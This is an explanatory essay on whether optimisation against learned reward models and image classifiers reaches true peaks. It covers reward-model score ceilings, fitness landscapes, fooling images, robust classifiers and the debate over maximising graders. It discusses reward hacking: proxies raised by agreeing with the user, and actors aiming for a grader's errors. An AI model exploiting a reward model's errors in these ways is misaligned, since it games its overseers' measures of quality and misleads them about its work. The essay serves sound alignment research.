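# Whether hill climbing on a learned reward model ever reaches a peak

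## What a peak means for a learned scorer

A reward model is a neural network that takes an output, usually an answer to a request, and returns a single number meant to reflect how much people would like it. Developers of language models use reward models because nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer. They collect judgements on a limited number of answers, from people or from another AI model, and train a network to reproduce those judgements. The network can then score far more answers than people could read. The wider technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became famous with the release of ChatGPT.

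Hill climbing is the simplest way to search for outputs that a learned scorer rates highly. It makes a small change to an output, keeps the change if the score rises, and repeats. The search may reach a peak, which is an output whose score no small change can raise, or it may keep finding changes that raise the score without improving the answer. Which outcome to expect depends first on what kind of quantity the score is.

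### From pairwise choices to a score

The training data consist of choices. A person sees a prompt and two answers to it, and picks the better one. To turn choices into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of contests. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the usual form in two steps. Give each answer a hidden strength p, a positive number, and suppose that a judge prefers answer y to answer y′ with probability p(y) / (p(y) + p(y′)). Then write each strength as e^r, so that r can be any number at all, positive or negative. The formula becomes

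P(y beats y′) = sigmoid(r(y) − r(y′)),

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 point gives a 73% chance of winning, 3 points give 95%, and 5 points a little over 99%.

To build the network, developers take a language model and replace the layer that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) with a small layer that outputs one number, r. For every pair in the data, they compute the loss −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) and adjust the network's weights to lower it. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.05 at a gap of 3 and 0.007 at a gap of 5, and it never reaches zero. When judges disagree about a pair, the best-fitting gap is finite. If three in four prefer y, for example, it is ln 3, or about 1.1. When all judges pick the same answer, a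 wider gap always lowers the loss, so the gap grows until training stops, usually after a single pass through the data.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that even with plenty of comparisons the method recovers the real reward only up to an additive constant. That constant can differ from one prompt to the next, since the comparisons are between answers to the same prompt. For this reason *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, recommends testing a reward model on held-out pairs and on its effects in use, and warns against taking the raw score as an absolute measure. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how the developers of InstructGPT, a forerunner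 of ChatGPT, had to set the zero by hand, shifting the scores until answers written by their labellers averaged 0.

The unit of a reward score is hardly more fixed than its zero point. In principle, one point is a fixed amount of log odds, but in practice the spread of scores differs between reward models. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) divides by the standard deviation before comparing margins. A score of 7 from one model therefore can't be compared directly with a score of 7 from another.

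So the training fixes only the differences between scores, and only among the outputs that people compared. We can hope that the network generalises to similar outputs, but its score for anything else is whatever the weights happen to produce. The formula also doesn't specify a value of r at which an answer would be as good as possible, and variants of the loss don't either. For Llama 2, Meta added a margin that called for a wider gap when a preference was strong than when it was weak, but a margin sets a minimum gap without limiting the scores themselves (Lambert notes that Meta dropped it for Llama 3). The score may still be bounded, because how large a network's output can get depends on its architecture.

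### Neighbours, peaks and ruggedness

Most of the vocabulary for this kind of search comes from evolutionary biology, where the score is fitness and the outputs are genomes or proteins. *Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes* (Pahujani and Krug, 2025) defines the terms for sequences of length L, with each position filled from an alphabet of a symbols, such as the 20 amino acids or the tokens of a language model. The output space is the set of all a^L sequences. Two sequences are neighbours if they differ at exactly one position. A landscape assigns a height, here the score, to every sequence, and a local peak is a sequence that scores at least as high as all its neighbours. Local search, or hill climbing, moves repeatedly from a sequence to a higher-scoring neighbour until it reaches a local peak and stops there.

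Whether an output is a peak therefore depends on both the scorer and the permitted moves. If the search can change two tokens at a time instead of one, many outputs that were peaks will no longer be peaks, even if the scorer stays the same.

Ruggedness is how many local peaks a landscape has and how readily they trap a climber. Counting the peaks in a large space is impossible, so researchers estimate ruggedness instead. *Set-based Multiobjective Fitness Landscapes* (2012) describes two common methods. One is to take a random walk and measure how far it goes before the heights are no longer correlated with each other. A long distance means the landscape is smooth. The other is to run many hill climbs and record how long they last.

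### Twenty million neighbours

A text of 200 tokens with a vocabulary of 100,000 has 19,999,800 neighbours, or about 20 million, because each position could hold any of 99,999 other tokens. Ronald Fisher argued that genomes with more dimensions are less likely to be at a maximum, because they must satisfy more inequalities. By the same reasoning, a text would hardly ever be a peak, since at least one of the 20 million changes would almost certainly raise its score. Sewall Wright, who introduced fitness landscapes in 1932, instead expected them to have many local peaks where populations get stuck.

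Suppose first that each text gets its score at random, independently of every other text. Biologists call this the House of Cards model, since changing one card means rebuilding from scratch. A text is a peak if it scores higher than all of its 20 million neighbours. Each text in that group is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance is about one in 20 million, and Fisher was right that peaks are rare. But there are 10^1000 texts of this length, so about 5 × 10^992 of them are peaks, and Wright was right that there are many. Pahujani and Krug settle the old dispute with this calculation.

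A climber on such a landscape soon stops at a peak. If it picks uphill steps at random, the average length of its walk is roughly the natural logarithm of the number of neighbours, according to *Phase transition in random adaptive walks on correlated fitness landscapes* (2014). For 20 million neighbours, that is about 17 steps. A greedy climber, which always moves to the best neighbour, takes an average of e − 1, or about 1.7, steps, calculated from the distribution of walk lengths in *Analysis of adaptive walks on NK fitness landscapes with different interaction schemes* (2015).

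Hill climbing also stops low compared with the best possible text. According to *Fitness landscapes and evolution*, about one sequence in N scores higher than a typical local peak on this landscape, where N is the number of neighbours each sequence has. If the scores follow a bell curve, such a peak is a little over 5 standard deviations above the average text, while the best of all 10^1000 texts would be about 68 standard deviations above it.

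Now suppose instead that each token adds an amount to the score that depends only on the token and its position. The best text has the best token in each of the 200 places. Barring ties, it is the only peak, and a climber can reach it from any starting point in at most 200 changes without ever lowering the score. This text has exactly as many neighbours as the other one, so the difference comes from how the changes interact.

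Biologists call such interaction epistasis. *A primer on model-guided exploration of fitness landscapes for biological sequence design* (Sinai and Kelsic, 2020) distinguishes cases where one change alters the size of another's effect from cases where it flips the sign. Only the second kind can create peaks, because in the first kind uphill steps remain uphill. For example, if it is true that a bridge is "always safe", replacing "always" with "never" makes the sentence false, and so does replacing "safe" with "unsafe", but making both changes keeps it true. A scorer that rewarded truth would give the two true versions high scores and the versions between them lower ones, so a hill climber limited to changing one word at a time could not get from one true version to the other.

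Real landscapes presumably lie between these extremes, and Stuart Kauffman's NK model, from biology, can be tuned to cover the range. Its score is a sum of parts, each of which depends on k positions. In the version that Pahujani and Krug present, k = 1 gives the single peak and k = L gives the House of Cards. They also describe a less obvious case that matters for neural networks, in which a curve transforms an additive total into the score. The landscape still has one peak if the curve only rises, however bent it is, but may have several if the curve rises and then falls. A scorer can therefore be strongly nonlinear and still have no lower peaks where a climber could get stuck.

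Sinai and Kelsic point out that hill climbing can take exponentially many steps to reach even a local peak if the landscape has sign-flipping interactions and good sequences are sparse. A search that is still gaining after ten thousand steps could therefore still be below a peak.

### Quality and error

Nothing so far distinguishes a good peak from a bad one. For that it helps to split the score in two. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write

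U = V + X,

where U is the proxy score, the number that the reward model returns, V is true quality, and X is the error. The split is always possible, since X is simply whatever remains when one subtracts V from U, provided that V is on the same scale. Because the zero of U is arbitrary, only changes in X mean anything.

Hill climbing chooses its steps using only U. Each step raises U, but the increase may come from V, from X, or from a gain in one that outweighs a loss in the other. A proxy-specific direction is a series of changes that raises U but not V, so X rises by at least as much as U. Adding confident phrases to a wrong answer might be one such direction, if the human judges tended to favor confidence.

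Such directions are almost unavoidable. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if it favours one of two policies (rules for producing outputs) while the true reward favours the other. They prove that if every randomised policy is allowed, any proxy is hackable unless it is constant or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. They acknowledge that this definition is strict. A single such pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, whether or not a search would ever find it. The definition also doesn't depend on reaching a peak. They use optimisation to mean only a process that tends to increase proxy reward, and such a process can do harm long before it stops.

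The error X is likely to be largest on off-distribution inputs, which are unlike those the network trained on. Optimisation itself produces such inputs. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) describes how a language model's answers shift as it trains against a reward model, until the reward model is scoring kinds of answers that were not in its training pairs.

KL divergence is the usual measure of how far the distribution of outputs has moved from the original model's. It is the logarithm of an output's new probability divided by its probability under the original model, averaged over the new outputs. It is zero if nothing has changed, and about 13.8 nats if a search always returns one text that had a one-in-a-million probability under the original model. Most RLHF systems subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the score to keep outputs in the region where the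 reward model's errors are small.

### Three claims in one phrase

People who worry that a search against a neural scorer will climb without end may have any of three things in mind: that the score has no upper limit, that the climber never meets a local peak, or that the peaks it does meet are not good outputs. Each claim needs its own test, so there are three questions to put to any scorer and any search:

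1. Is the score bounded?
2. Does the climber stall, and at what height?
3. Is the place where it stalls any good?

The answers can come in almost any combination. Suppose a scorer gives a text of n exclamation marks the score 1 − 1/n, with no limit on length. Adding an exclamation mark always raises the score but never takes it past 1, so the score is bounded but has no peak. On a House of Cards landscape with bell-curve scores, extended to texts of every length, scores have no upper limit, yet the climber stops almost at once. For the third claim, Skalse and colleagues describe a household robot with three rooms to clean, each worth 1 to the owner, and a proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic. The proxy cannot exceed 1, and the climb ends as soon as the attic is clean, with the bedroom and the kitchen still dirty.

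Taken literally, the first two claims are false of every working reward model. Kwa and colleagues note that a model with a finite context window (the maximum length of text it can take in) has a finite number of possible inputs, so its scores have a maximum. A strict climber never returns to a text it has left, so in a finite space it must eventually stop. But there are 10^1000 texts of 200 tokens alone, so these limits have little practical use by themselves. The practical question is whether the maximum is low enough, and the stall early enough, to affect a search that somebody could actually run.

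The third question needs a standard of comparison. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses the policy from which the search began. It counts a search as reward hacking if optimising the proxy leaves true reward lower than it was at the start. A search could pass that test and still do poorly if it stalled slightly above its starting point when much better outputs were within reach.

A popular view holds that natural fitness has peaks because the parts of a protein have to work together physically, so nearly any change to an already good protein makes it worse, and evolution stops there. On the same view, a neural scorer has no peaks, because no physical constraint limits its score and some change will always raise it. Sinai and Kelsic hold that interactions between mutations fill biological landscapes with local optima, and they warn that learned models of those landscapes can "behave pathologically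 outside their training domain". That could mean a slope that keeps rising, or it could mean many false peaks. The ruggedness of natural fitness also has to be measured, and *Evolutionary accessibility in tunably rugged fitness landscapes* (2012) places the landscapes measured by then somewhere between smooth and maximally rugged. If the popular view is correct, a climber on measured fitness should soon run out of uphill steps, while a climber on a network's estimate of the same fitness should keep finding them.

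## Scores far from the training data, with and without layer normalisation

Some neural networks really do have no upper limit on their output, and a very small one is enough to see why. A ReLU unit, the commonest building block of simple networks, computes max(0, z), so it leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Take a network with one input, x, and three such units:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1) + 1.5 ReLU(x − 2).

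As x increases, each unit switches on at one point and stays on. Between 0 and 1 only the first unit is on, and the slope is 1. The second switches on at 1, which makes the slope −1 until x reaches 2. Beyond 2 all three are on, and the slope is 1 − 2 + 1.5 = 0.5. Suppose that the training data all lie between 0 and 2. In that range the score has a peak at f(1) = 1 and is 0 at either end. Beyond 2 the score rises again without limit, with f(4) = 1 and f(100) = 49. A hill climber that starts at 0.5 therefore stops at the peak, but one that starts at 2.1 never stops. If the third weight were 0.5 instead of 1.5, the score would keep falling beyond 2, and the network might fit the training data equally well.

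Large ReLU networks behave in the same way. If the input is tv, where v is a fixed direction and t keeps growing, a unit in the first layer receives t(w·v) + b. Once t is large enough, the sign of that number can't change, so every first-layer unit either stays at zero or follows a straight line. The second layer then receives only straight lines, and the same argument applies to it and to each later layer, up to the output. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives an early proof and concludes that, in almost any direction, a classifier's confidence in some class approaches 100%. It also notes that the proof needs inputs that can grow without limit, whereas pixel values are bounded.

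Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that the last bend usually isn't very far out, though in principle it could be. They proved that in very wide two-layer networks, the difference between the slope and its final value shrinks in inverse proportion to distance from the origin. In their experiments, straight lines fitted the predictions just outside the training range almost perfectly (R² above 0.99).

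### What one normalisation layer changes

Layer normalisation takes the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. A common variant, RMSNorm, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Suppose a layer outputs the pair (t, 1), and t grows as the input moves away from the data. After RMSNorm, the first number no longer rises in a straight line with t. It is 1 at t = 1, 1.34 at t = 3 and 1.41 at t = 10, and it levels off below the square root of 2.

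Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne turned this into a theorem about trained networks in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025). They use the neural tangent kernel, Θ(x, x′), which measures how strongly a training step on input x′ changes the output at x. In an infinitely wide network, the kernel stays fixed during training. The trained network's prediction at x, averaged over random starting weights, is then a weighted sum of Θ(x, x′) over the training inputs x′. The prediction can therefore grow without limit only if the kernel does.

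Without layer normalisation, the kernel grows with the size of x, and their Theorem 3.1 shows that the average prediction is unbounded for some finite training set. The proof uses training inputs that all lie at acute angles to one another, so the growing terms can't all cancel. Theorem 3.3 covers networks with at least one layer normalisation, at any position. The normalisation divides the growing signal by its own size, and does the same to the gradients, so Θ(x, x) never exceeds a constant. For every finite training set, the average prediction therefore stays within a finite bound, however far x is from the data.

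Both theorems assume infinite width, fully connected layers, ReLU-like activations and training on squared error until convergence. The training inputs must also be distinguishable under the kernel. Ziomek and colleagues extend the second theorem to most popular activations and to other architectures that begin with a linear layer followed by a normalisation.

If the whole signal passes through a normalisation, the later layers only receive vectors of limited length, so any one network with fixed weights has a finite maximum. But that maximum depends on the weights, and Proposition 3.4 shows that no single bound covers all the weights that fit the training data equally well. The proof appends two constants to the list of values to be normalised, one very large and positive, the other very large and negative. These dominate the standard deviation, so the normalisation divides every ordinary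 input by nearly the same number, and the next layer multiplies by that number again. The normalisation then has almost no effect until the signal is as large as the constants, which can be arbitrarily large. Theorem 3.3 rules this out only by relying on a theory of training, the infinite-width theory, in which gradient descent from a random start doesn't arrive at such weights.

Real networks have finite width, so Ziomek and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 128 units on three one-dimensional datasets of 100 points each: a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola. Training lasted 3,000 passes. One network had no layer normalisation, and the others had it before the first hidden layer, the second, or both. Averaged over five random seeds, the plain network's predictions continued beyond the data in the direction they had at its edge, while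 the normalised networks' predictions soon levelled off. The position of the normalisation made little difference.

Levelling off is sometimes wrong. On the straight-line dataset, only the network without normalisation continued the line. Normalisation did help on a real dataset of 45,730 protein structures, where networks trained on proteins with a small surface area predicted a structural measurement for larger ones. They explained about 50% of the variance with normalisation and 31% without, although they were almost equally accurate on small proteins. Ziomek and colleagues claim to have made extrapolation stable, but not to have solved it.

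The theorem doesn't carry over directly to reward models, partly because they have finite width. Another reason is that the Bradley-Terry loss has no minimum on pairs where all judges agree, so there may be no converged network for the theorem to apply to. But for a reward model whose weights are already fixed, a much simpler calculation gives an upper bound on its score.

### The ceiling of a transformer reward model

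A typical reward model is a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all language models, with a linear layer called the head on top. For each token the transformer produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers. The score is

r = w·h + b,

where h is the hidden state of the last token after a final normalisation, w is the head's list of weights, and b is a constant that many models omit. The normalisation also multiplies each entry by a learned gain.

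If all the gains are 1, the mean square of the d entries of h is at most 1, so the length of h is at most √d. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the product w·h can't exceed the length of w times the length of h. For d = 4,096, √d is 64, so a head of length 1 gives scores between −64 and 64. A constant b shifts both limits, and unequal gains multiply them by at most the largest gain.

A head length of 1 is realistic at the start of training. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, describe a common practice of drawing the d head weights at random with variance 1/(d + 1), which makes the head's length almost 1. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists a default standard deviation of 0.02 for Llama models, which would make the length about 1.28 and the ceiling about 82. Training then changes both the head and the gains,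 so the exact ceiling must be calculated from the finished model's weights. Hong and colleagues also found that Bradley-Terry training makes the lengths of the hidden states vary more, and they consider this the main source of overoptimisation. In a model with a final normalisation, unequal gains allow the lengths to vary, but none can exceed the largest gain times √d.

Current open reward models mostly fit this description. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a linear head on the last token's state as the standard design. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open reward models from five families, and all eight have such a head, on hidden states of 1,024 to 6,144 dimensions. With unit gains and heads of length 1, their ceilings would range from 32 to about 78. The final normalisation is easy to miss because it belongs to the underlying language model. *reward-lens*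 (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for inspecting reward models, keeps it between the last layer and the head. *modeling tcss*, a public copy of the Llama code, follows the same order, normalising the hidden state and returning it before applying the linear layer.

*CRISP* (2026) builds its reward models on Qwen3, which also normalises its final hidden state, so the score as a function of the text has an upper bound. The paper describes the score as unbounded, which is true of the linear layer alone because no squashing function follows it.

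Newer designs are unlikely to remove the limit by accident. *Gated Removal of Normalization in Transformers Enables Stable Training and Efficient Inference* (2026) phases out a transformer's internal normalisations but keeps the final one by default. *Transformers without Normalization* (Zhu, 2025) replaces normalisation with a scaled tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, which leads to the same kind of limit. ArmoRM, one of the two models that Nadaf examined, combines 19 linear scores using weights that depend on the prompt. Those weights are fixed for any one prompt, so the combined score is also bounded.

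The main exceptions are generative reward models, which write a judgement in words. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) compares them with scalar reward models on the same benchmarks. But the linear head remains competitive. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that its Bradley-Terry models outperformed all earlier open reward models on average across seven benchmarks.

### A finite number of texts and of scores

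The finite context window also guarantees a maximum score, with or without normalisation, because it limits the number of possible texts. According to NVIDIA's *Model Overview* for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, the model accepts at most 4,096 tokens. Its vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10^20,900 possible texts. The endless slope of a ReLU network has no exact counterpart in a search over these texts, which can't move indefinitely along a ray because each position holds one of a fixed set of tokens. The search can only swap tokens or add more, up to the length limit.

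Computer arithmetic can put a useful limit on the length of a climb, which such a huge number does not. Skywork's example code for its 8-billion-parameter reward model loads it in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only 128 values between each power of two and the next. If the score comes out in that format, a climber that starts at 1 and accepts only higher scores can make at most 768 successful changes before it reaches 64. Between 32 and 64, the possible scores are 0.25 apart, so smaller improvements may be lost to rounding and the climber may stall for that reason alone. In the ordinary 32-bit format, the limit between 1 and 64 is about 50 million changes.

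### Room below the ceiling

The score is bounded, but the bound is loose. On pairs from a standard benchmark, Nadaf found that Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model scored preferred answers above rejected ones by an average of 4.5 to 9.4 points, depending on the category. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an answer with a 9.4-point lead has a 99.99% chance of being preferred. A range from −64 to 64 allows gaps more than 13 times as wide, which would make no sense as preferences.

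There may also be no text that scores near the ceiling of 64. To reach it, the hidden state would have to point in exactly the same direction as the head. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions would typically score about 1 point above or below zero, and a score of 10 would need a cosine of only 0.16 with the head. Real hidden states aren't random, so these figures show only what scores the geometry allows. Experiments on real reward models are needed to show how high a search can get.

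Even when the score has a ceiling, it may still be rising beyond the range of ordinary answers. Nadaf took a direction in Skywork's hidden states that corresponds to agreeing with the user, and added varying amounts of it to those states. The score rose almost linearly, by about 1 point per unit, over the whole range tested. The cosine between this direction and the head was 0.34. With unit gains and a head of length 1, the score would eventually level off at 0.34 × 64, or about 22, as more of the direction was added just before the final normalisation. A climber that could find texts with the same effect could therefore gain a good deal from agreement before the normalisation made much difference.

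The ceiling on the score doesn't limit how abruptly the score can change either. *Hista and Numca* (2026) derives a worst-case slope for RMSNorm, equal to the largest gain divided by √ε, where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With unit gains and Llama's default ε of one millionth, this slope is 1,000. RMSNorm gets this steep only when its input vector is close to zero, which may hardly ever happen. Still, the ceiling allows both a long, smooth climb and a rugged landscape where changing a single token moves the score a long way.

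## Images that maximise a classifier, and the dispute about the most face-like face

An image classifier's score has a ceiling of 100%. Its last step, softmax, converts each class's raw score z into a confidence between 0 and 100% by dividing e^z by the sum of e^z over all classes. The results are also easy to judge, because anyone can see whether an image that scores 99% as a starfish looks like one. The best-known search for images that maximise a classifier's confidence is more than a decade old.

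### Static that scores as a digit

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that two networks would label with near-certainty. The networks were AlexNet, trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and LeNet, which classifies the handwritten digits of MNIST. Their evolutionary algorithm keeps the best image so far for each class. It picks one of these images, alters it at random and runs the network on the result. If the new image gets a higher confidence for any class than that class's current best image, it replaces that image. The highest confidence for each class can only go up, as in hill climbing, but an altered copy of one class's image can become the best image for another class, which gives the search extra ways around a local peak.

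They stored the images in two ways. The direct encoding lists every pixel and starts from random noise. The indirect encoding stores a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position, so it tends to produce symmetrical or repeating patterns.

In fewer than 50 generations, the direct encoding produced images that LeNet classified as each digit with 99.99% confidence, but the images looked like static. The indirect encoding produced images with more strokes, but people still couldn't recognise the digits.

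On ImageNet, the direct encoding stalled. After 20,000 generations the median confidence was 21.59%, although 45 classes had images above 99%. The mutation schedule could account for much of the stall. Each image consisted of 196,608 numbers, and each number at first had a 10% chance of changing, so a typical mutation altered about 20,000 of them. The rate halved every 1,000 generations. By generation 15,000, the average mutation changed less than one number, which would have slowed the search greatly on any landscape. Local peaks are another obvious possible cause, and Nguyen and colleagues mention that one might have expected evolution to fail because of them.

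Gradient ascent did much better than random mutation on the same pixels. It calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's confidence, then changes all the pixels at once in the direction that raises confidence fastest. Starting near the average ImageNet image, it found mostly unrecognisable images that the classifier labelled with 99.99% confidence. So there were routes uphill, at least from that starting point, that random mutation had missed.

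The indirect encoding reached a median confidence of 88.11% in 5,000 generations, about the same as for real photographs. It did worst on dogs and cats. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the network was harder to fool about these because it had seen more of them than of anything else. They also suggest that the number of breeds in ImageNet matters, since an image must score high for one breed and low for all the rest. If two breeds have equal raw scores, neither can get more than 50% confidence, however high those scores are. In that case the climber stalls because softmax compares the classes, and the target breed's raw score may still be able to rise a lot.

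None of these runs shows that a search reached a true peak. Gradient ascent stopped when confidence reached 99.99%, where the target class led all the others combined by ln 9,999, or about 9.2 points of raw score. Nothing suggests that this was the largest possible lead.

The high-scoring images shared some features with the objects the classifier took them for. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. Many images repeated one motif, and when Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the copies, confidence often fell slightly. Adding copies is thus a visible way to raise the proxy score without making the image more like the object.

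The indirect encoding could produce better images. On a website called Picbreeder, people had used the same kind of encoding to evolve images by choosing the ones they liked, and had ended up with recognisable objects. AlexNet's labels for these often matched the names the breeders had given them. A similar search therefore found good images when people did the scoring, which indicates that the poor results came mostly from the network's score.

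Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation is that a classifier learns only how to tell classes apart. In a space with so many dimensions, the region it assigns to starfish can be vastly larger than the part that contains pictures of starfish. Deep inside that region, the classifier's confidence can be very high even though no training image is nearby.

### Training against small changes

A different way of training the classifier can change what gradient ascent finds. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, took a standard network, ResNet-50, with default settings and trained it adversarially. Ordinary training lowers the average loss L(x, y) over images x with labels y. Adversarial training lowers the average of

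max L(x + δ, y), taken over all changes δ up to a fixed size.

For each image, the training procedure searches for the small change that most increases the network's error, then adjusts the weights to reduce that error.

A toy example shows why this alters the uphill direction. Suppose a classifier must separate cats from dogs using two independent features. One is ear shape, a bold feature that measures +2 for cats and −2 for dogs and has the expected sign in 95% of images. The other is a faint pattern spread over 10,000 pixels, which averages +0.2 for cats and −0.2 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The pattern shifts each pixel by only 0.002 on average, but it has the expected sign in 97.7% of images.

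The best ordinary classifier weights each feature by the evidence it provides, so its log odds for "cat" are 40 times the faint feature plus about 1.5 times the ear feature. The steepest direction uphill is therefore almost entirely along the faint feature. Moving an image by 0.5 in that direction adds 20 to the log odds, but a person would see no difference.

If an adversary can move every training image by up to 0.5, the worst move against a linear scorer lowers the correct class's lead by 0.5 times the length of the weight vector. If the scorer used only the faint pattern, its average lead would be 0.2 times that length, and the adversary could make it wrong about nearly every image. If it used only ear shape, its lead would be 2 times that length in 95% of images, so the adversary could cause few extra errors. The best weights under this training make the ear feature a little more than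 twice as important as the faint one. Gradient ascent then mostly changes the ears but still adds some of the faint pattern. Training against larger moves would further reduce the faint pattern's share of the change.

To generate an image, Santurkar and colleagues drew a random seed from a bell-curve distribution fitted to the pixels of real images in the target class. They then raised the class score by gradient ascent while keeping the image within a fixed distance of the seed. Randomly selected results from many ImageNet classes are mostly recognisable as the intended objects. The same method turned rough sketches of animals into realistic pictures and filled in missing parts of photographs.

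The robust classifier labelled only 45% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with about 57% for AlexNet. A scorer's accuracy on ordinary images is therefore a poor guide to what a search for higher scores will find.

Robust training favours prominent features, which may be the wrong ones. Santurkar and colleagues had this problem when they used one kind of robust classifier to turn horses into zebras. They explain that on such a simple task a classifier may rely on backgrounds, in which case raising its score does little to make the horse look like a zebra.

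The quality of the generated images also depends on how it is measured. The Inception Score uses another classifier, and is higher when that classifier labels the images confidently and the images cover a variety of classes. On ImageNet, the robust classifier's images scored 259, compared with 332 for real images and 233 for BigGAN, then the leading image generator. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower values are better. BigGAN did much better on this measure, scoring 7.4 against 36.0. Santurkar and colleagues explain the contrast by calling their samples "essentially adversarial examples", which tend to raise the confidence of other classifiers too. The Inception Score is itself a learned proxy, and the search apparently raised it partly through this effect rather than by producing better images.

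Researchers disagree about why robust classifiers have such useful gradients. *MAGIC* (2022), which also generates images from a robust classifier, describes two explanations. One is that adversarial training makes the network learn more high-level features, and the other, a conjecture by Kim and colleagues, is that it keeps the gradients closer to the set of natural images. Either would explain why recognisable objects appear near a sensible seed, but neither guarantees that the highest-scoring image of all would be recognisable. Santurkar and colleagues' experiment can't settle that, because the search had to stay close to its seed, and an image at the edge of the permitted region may have better-scoring neighbours just outside it.

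### What the most face-like face would be

The highest-scoring image became the subject of a dispute about AI risk. In 2022 Katja Grace, an AI researcher, questioned the argument that a network's version of human values would leave out something vital because those values are so complex. Grace pointed out that faces are complex too, and networks generate faces that look entirely real.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that the right test is to ask the network for "the faciest possible thing" and see whether the result looks human, rather than to judge it by realistic samples.

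Much of the discussion that followed was about what such a request would mean. One commenter took it to mean the most probable face according to a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers into an image. The numbers follow bell curves centred on zero, so the most probable list is all zeros. The generator StyleGAN2-ADA turns that list into an ordinary human face. Others took Soares to mean the image that scores highest on a classifier or a discriminator (a network trained to tell real images from generated ones). They expected that image to look nothing like a person.

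A defender of Soares argued that the second reading is the one that matters, because people want a learned measure of value so that they can use it to make choices. Someone who wants an excellent essay doesn't want the most probable essay, which might be a single word. The reply was that a good generator draws samples rather than maximising anything, and the sensible request is for a sample from the good essays.

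Bayes' rule shows how the two requests differ. For an image x,

log P(x | face) = log P(face | x) + log P(x) − log P(face).

A classifier estimates the first term on the right. The second term measures how common such an image is, and the third is the same for every image. If a photograph gets 90% confidence as a face and a patch of static gets 99.99%, the static scores only 0.105 nats higher on the first term. If the static is also 1,000 nats less probable as an image, its total is about 1,000 nats lower. The first term would have to be multiplied by about 9,500 for the static to match the photograph.

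This example depends heavily on the ceiling on confidence. No image can score more than 0.105 nats above the photograph on the first term, because confidence stops at 100%. A reward model's score can differ by tens of points between texts, so a search that adds such a score to a text's log probability can move much further from ordinary texts.

Grace, Soares and the commenters who insisted on sampling can all be right at once, because their claims are about different things. Grace's claim is about what a network can learn, and realistic samples are good evidence for it. Soares's is about the peaks of a scorer, and the commenters' is about the search method. Nguyen and colleagues' fooling images support Soares's claim for ordinary classifiers, although they show that many bad images score very high, not that the highest-scoring image is bad. Santurkar and colleagues changed how the classifier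 was trained, kept gradient ascent, and got recognisable objects, but only with a limit on how far the search could go. Their results are evidence against the idea that any search guided only by a classifier must end in static.

Diffusion models turn noise into an image over many small steps. In classifier guidance, each step also follows the gradient of a classifier, which pushes the image towards a chosen class while the diffusion model keeps it realistic. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) compares ordinary and robust classifiers as guides, starting from the same random seeds, and finds that the robust one leads to better images. The classifier's gradients therefore still affect the result when a diffusion model constrains the search.

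Soares's defender accepted that guidance works for faces but argued that it works by trading quality for typicality. Faces are typical of the images such models train on. The commenter predicted, without running the experiment, that if someone trained a diffusion model on every kind of image except faces and then guided it towards faces with a classifier, good faces would be very hard or impossible to get. The difficulty is real, because a sampler is most useful when the best outputs resemble what it has already seen, and someone searching for an unusually good output may want one that doesn't.

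### Whether to maximise a grader at all

In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, went further and argued against a design found in many proposals for safe AI, in which an actor suggests plans and a grader scores them. If the actor's only goal is a high grade, it looks for any input that gets one, including inputs that fool the grader. Turner expects that nobody will build a grader that withstands this, even for simple goals such as making diamonds or moving a strawberry, and concludes that developers should drop such designs.

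Part of the argument rests on the optimizer's curse, which is that whoever picks the highest-rated of many options also tends to pick the one whose rating is most inflated. If ten options are equally good and their ratings have independent bell-curve errors, the highest rating is too high by an average of 1.5 standard deviations. With a million options, it is too high by an average of 4.9. Turner worries more about an actor that understands the grader and can aim for its worst errors, which may be far larger than any that random sampling would find. Gradient ascent on a classifier is a simple case, since it uses the network's own weights to find changes that raise the score.

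Turner thinks limiting the grade to between 0 and 1 would not help much, because many bad plans would probably also get the top grade. This happened with LeNet, whose confidence can't exceed 100% and was at least 99.99% for static.

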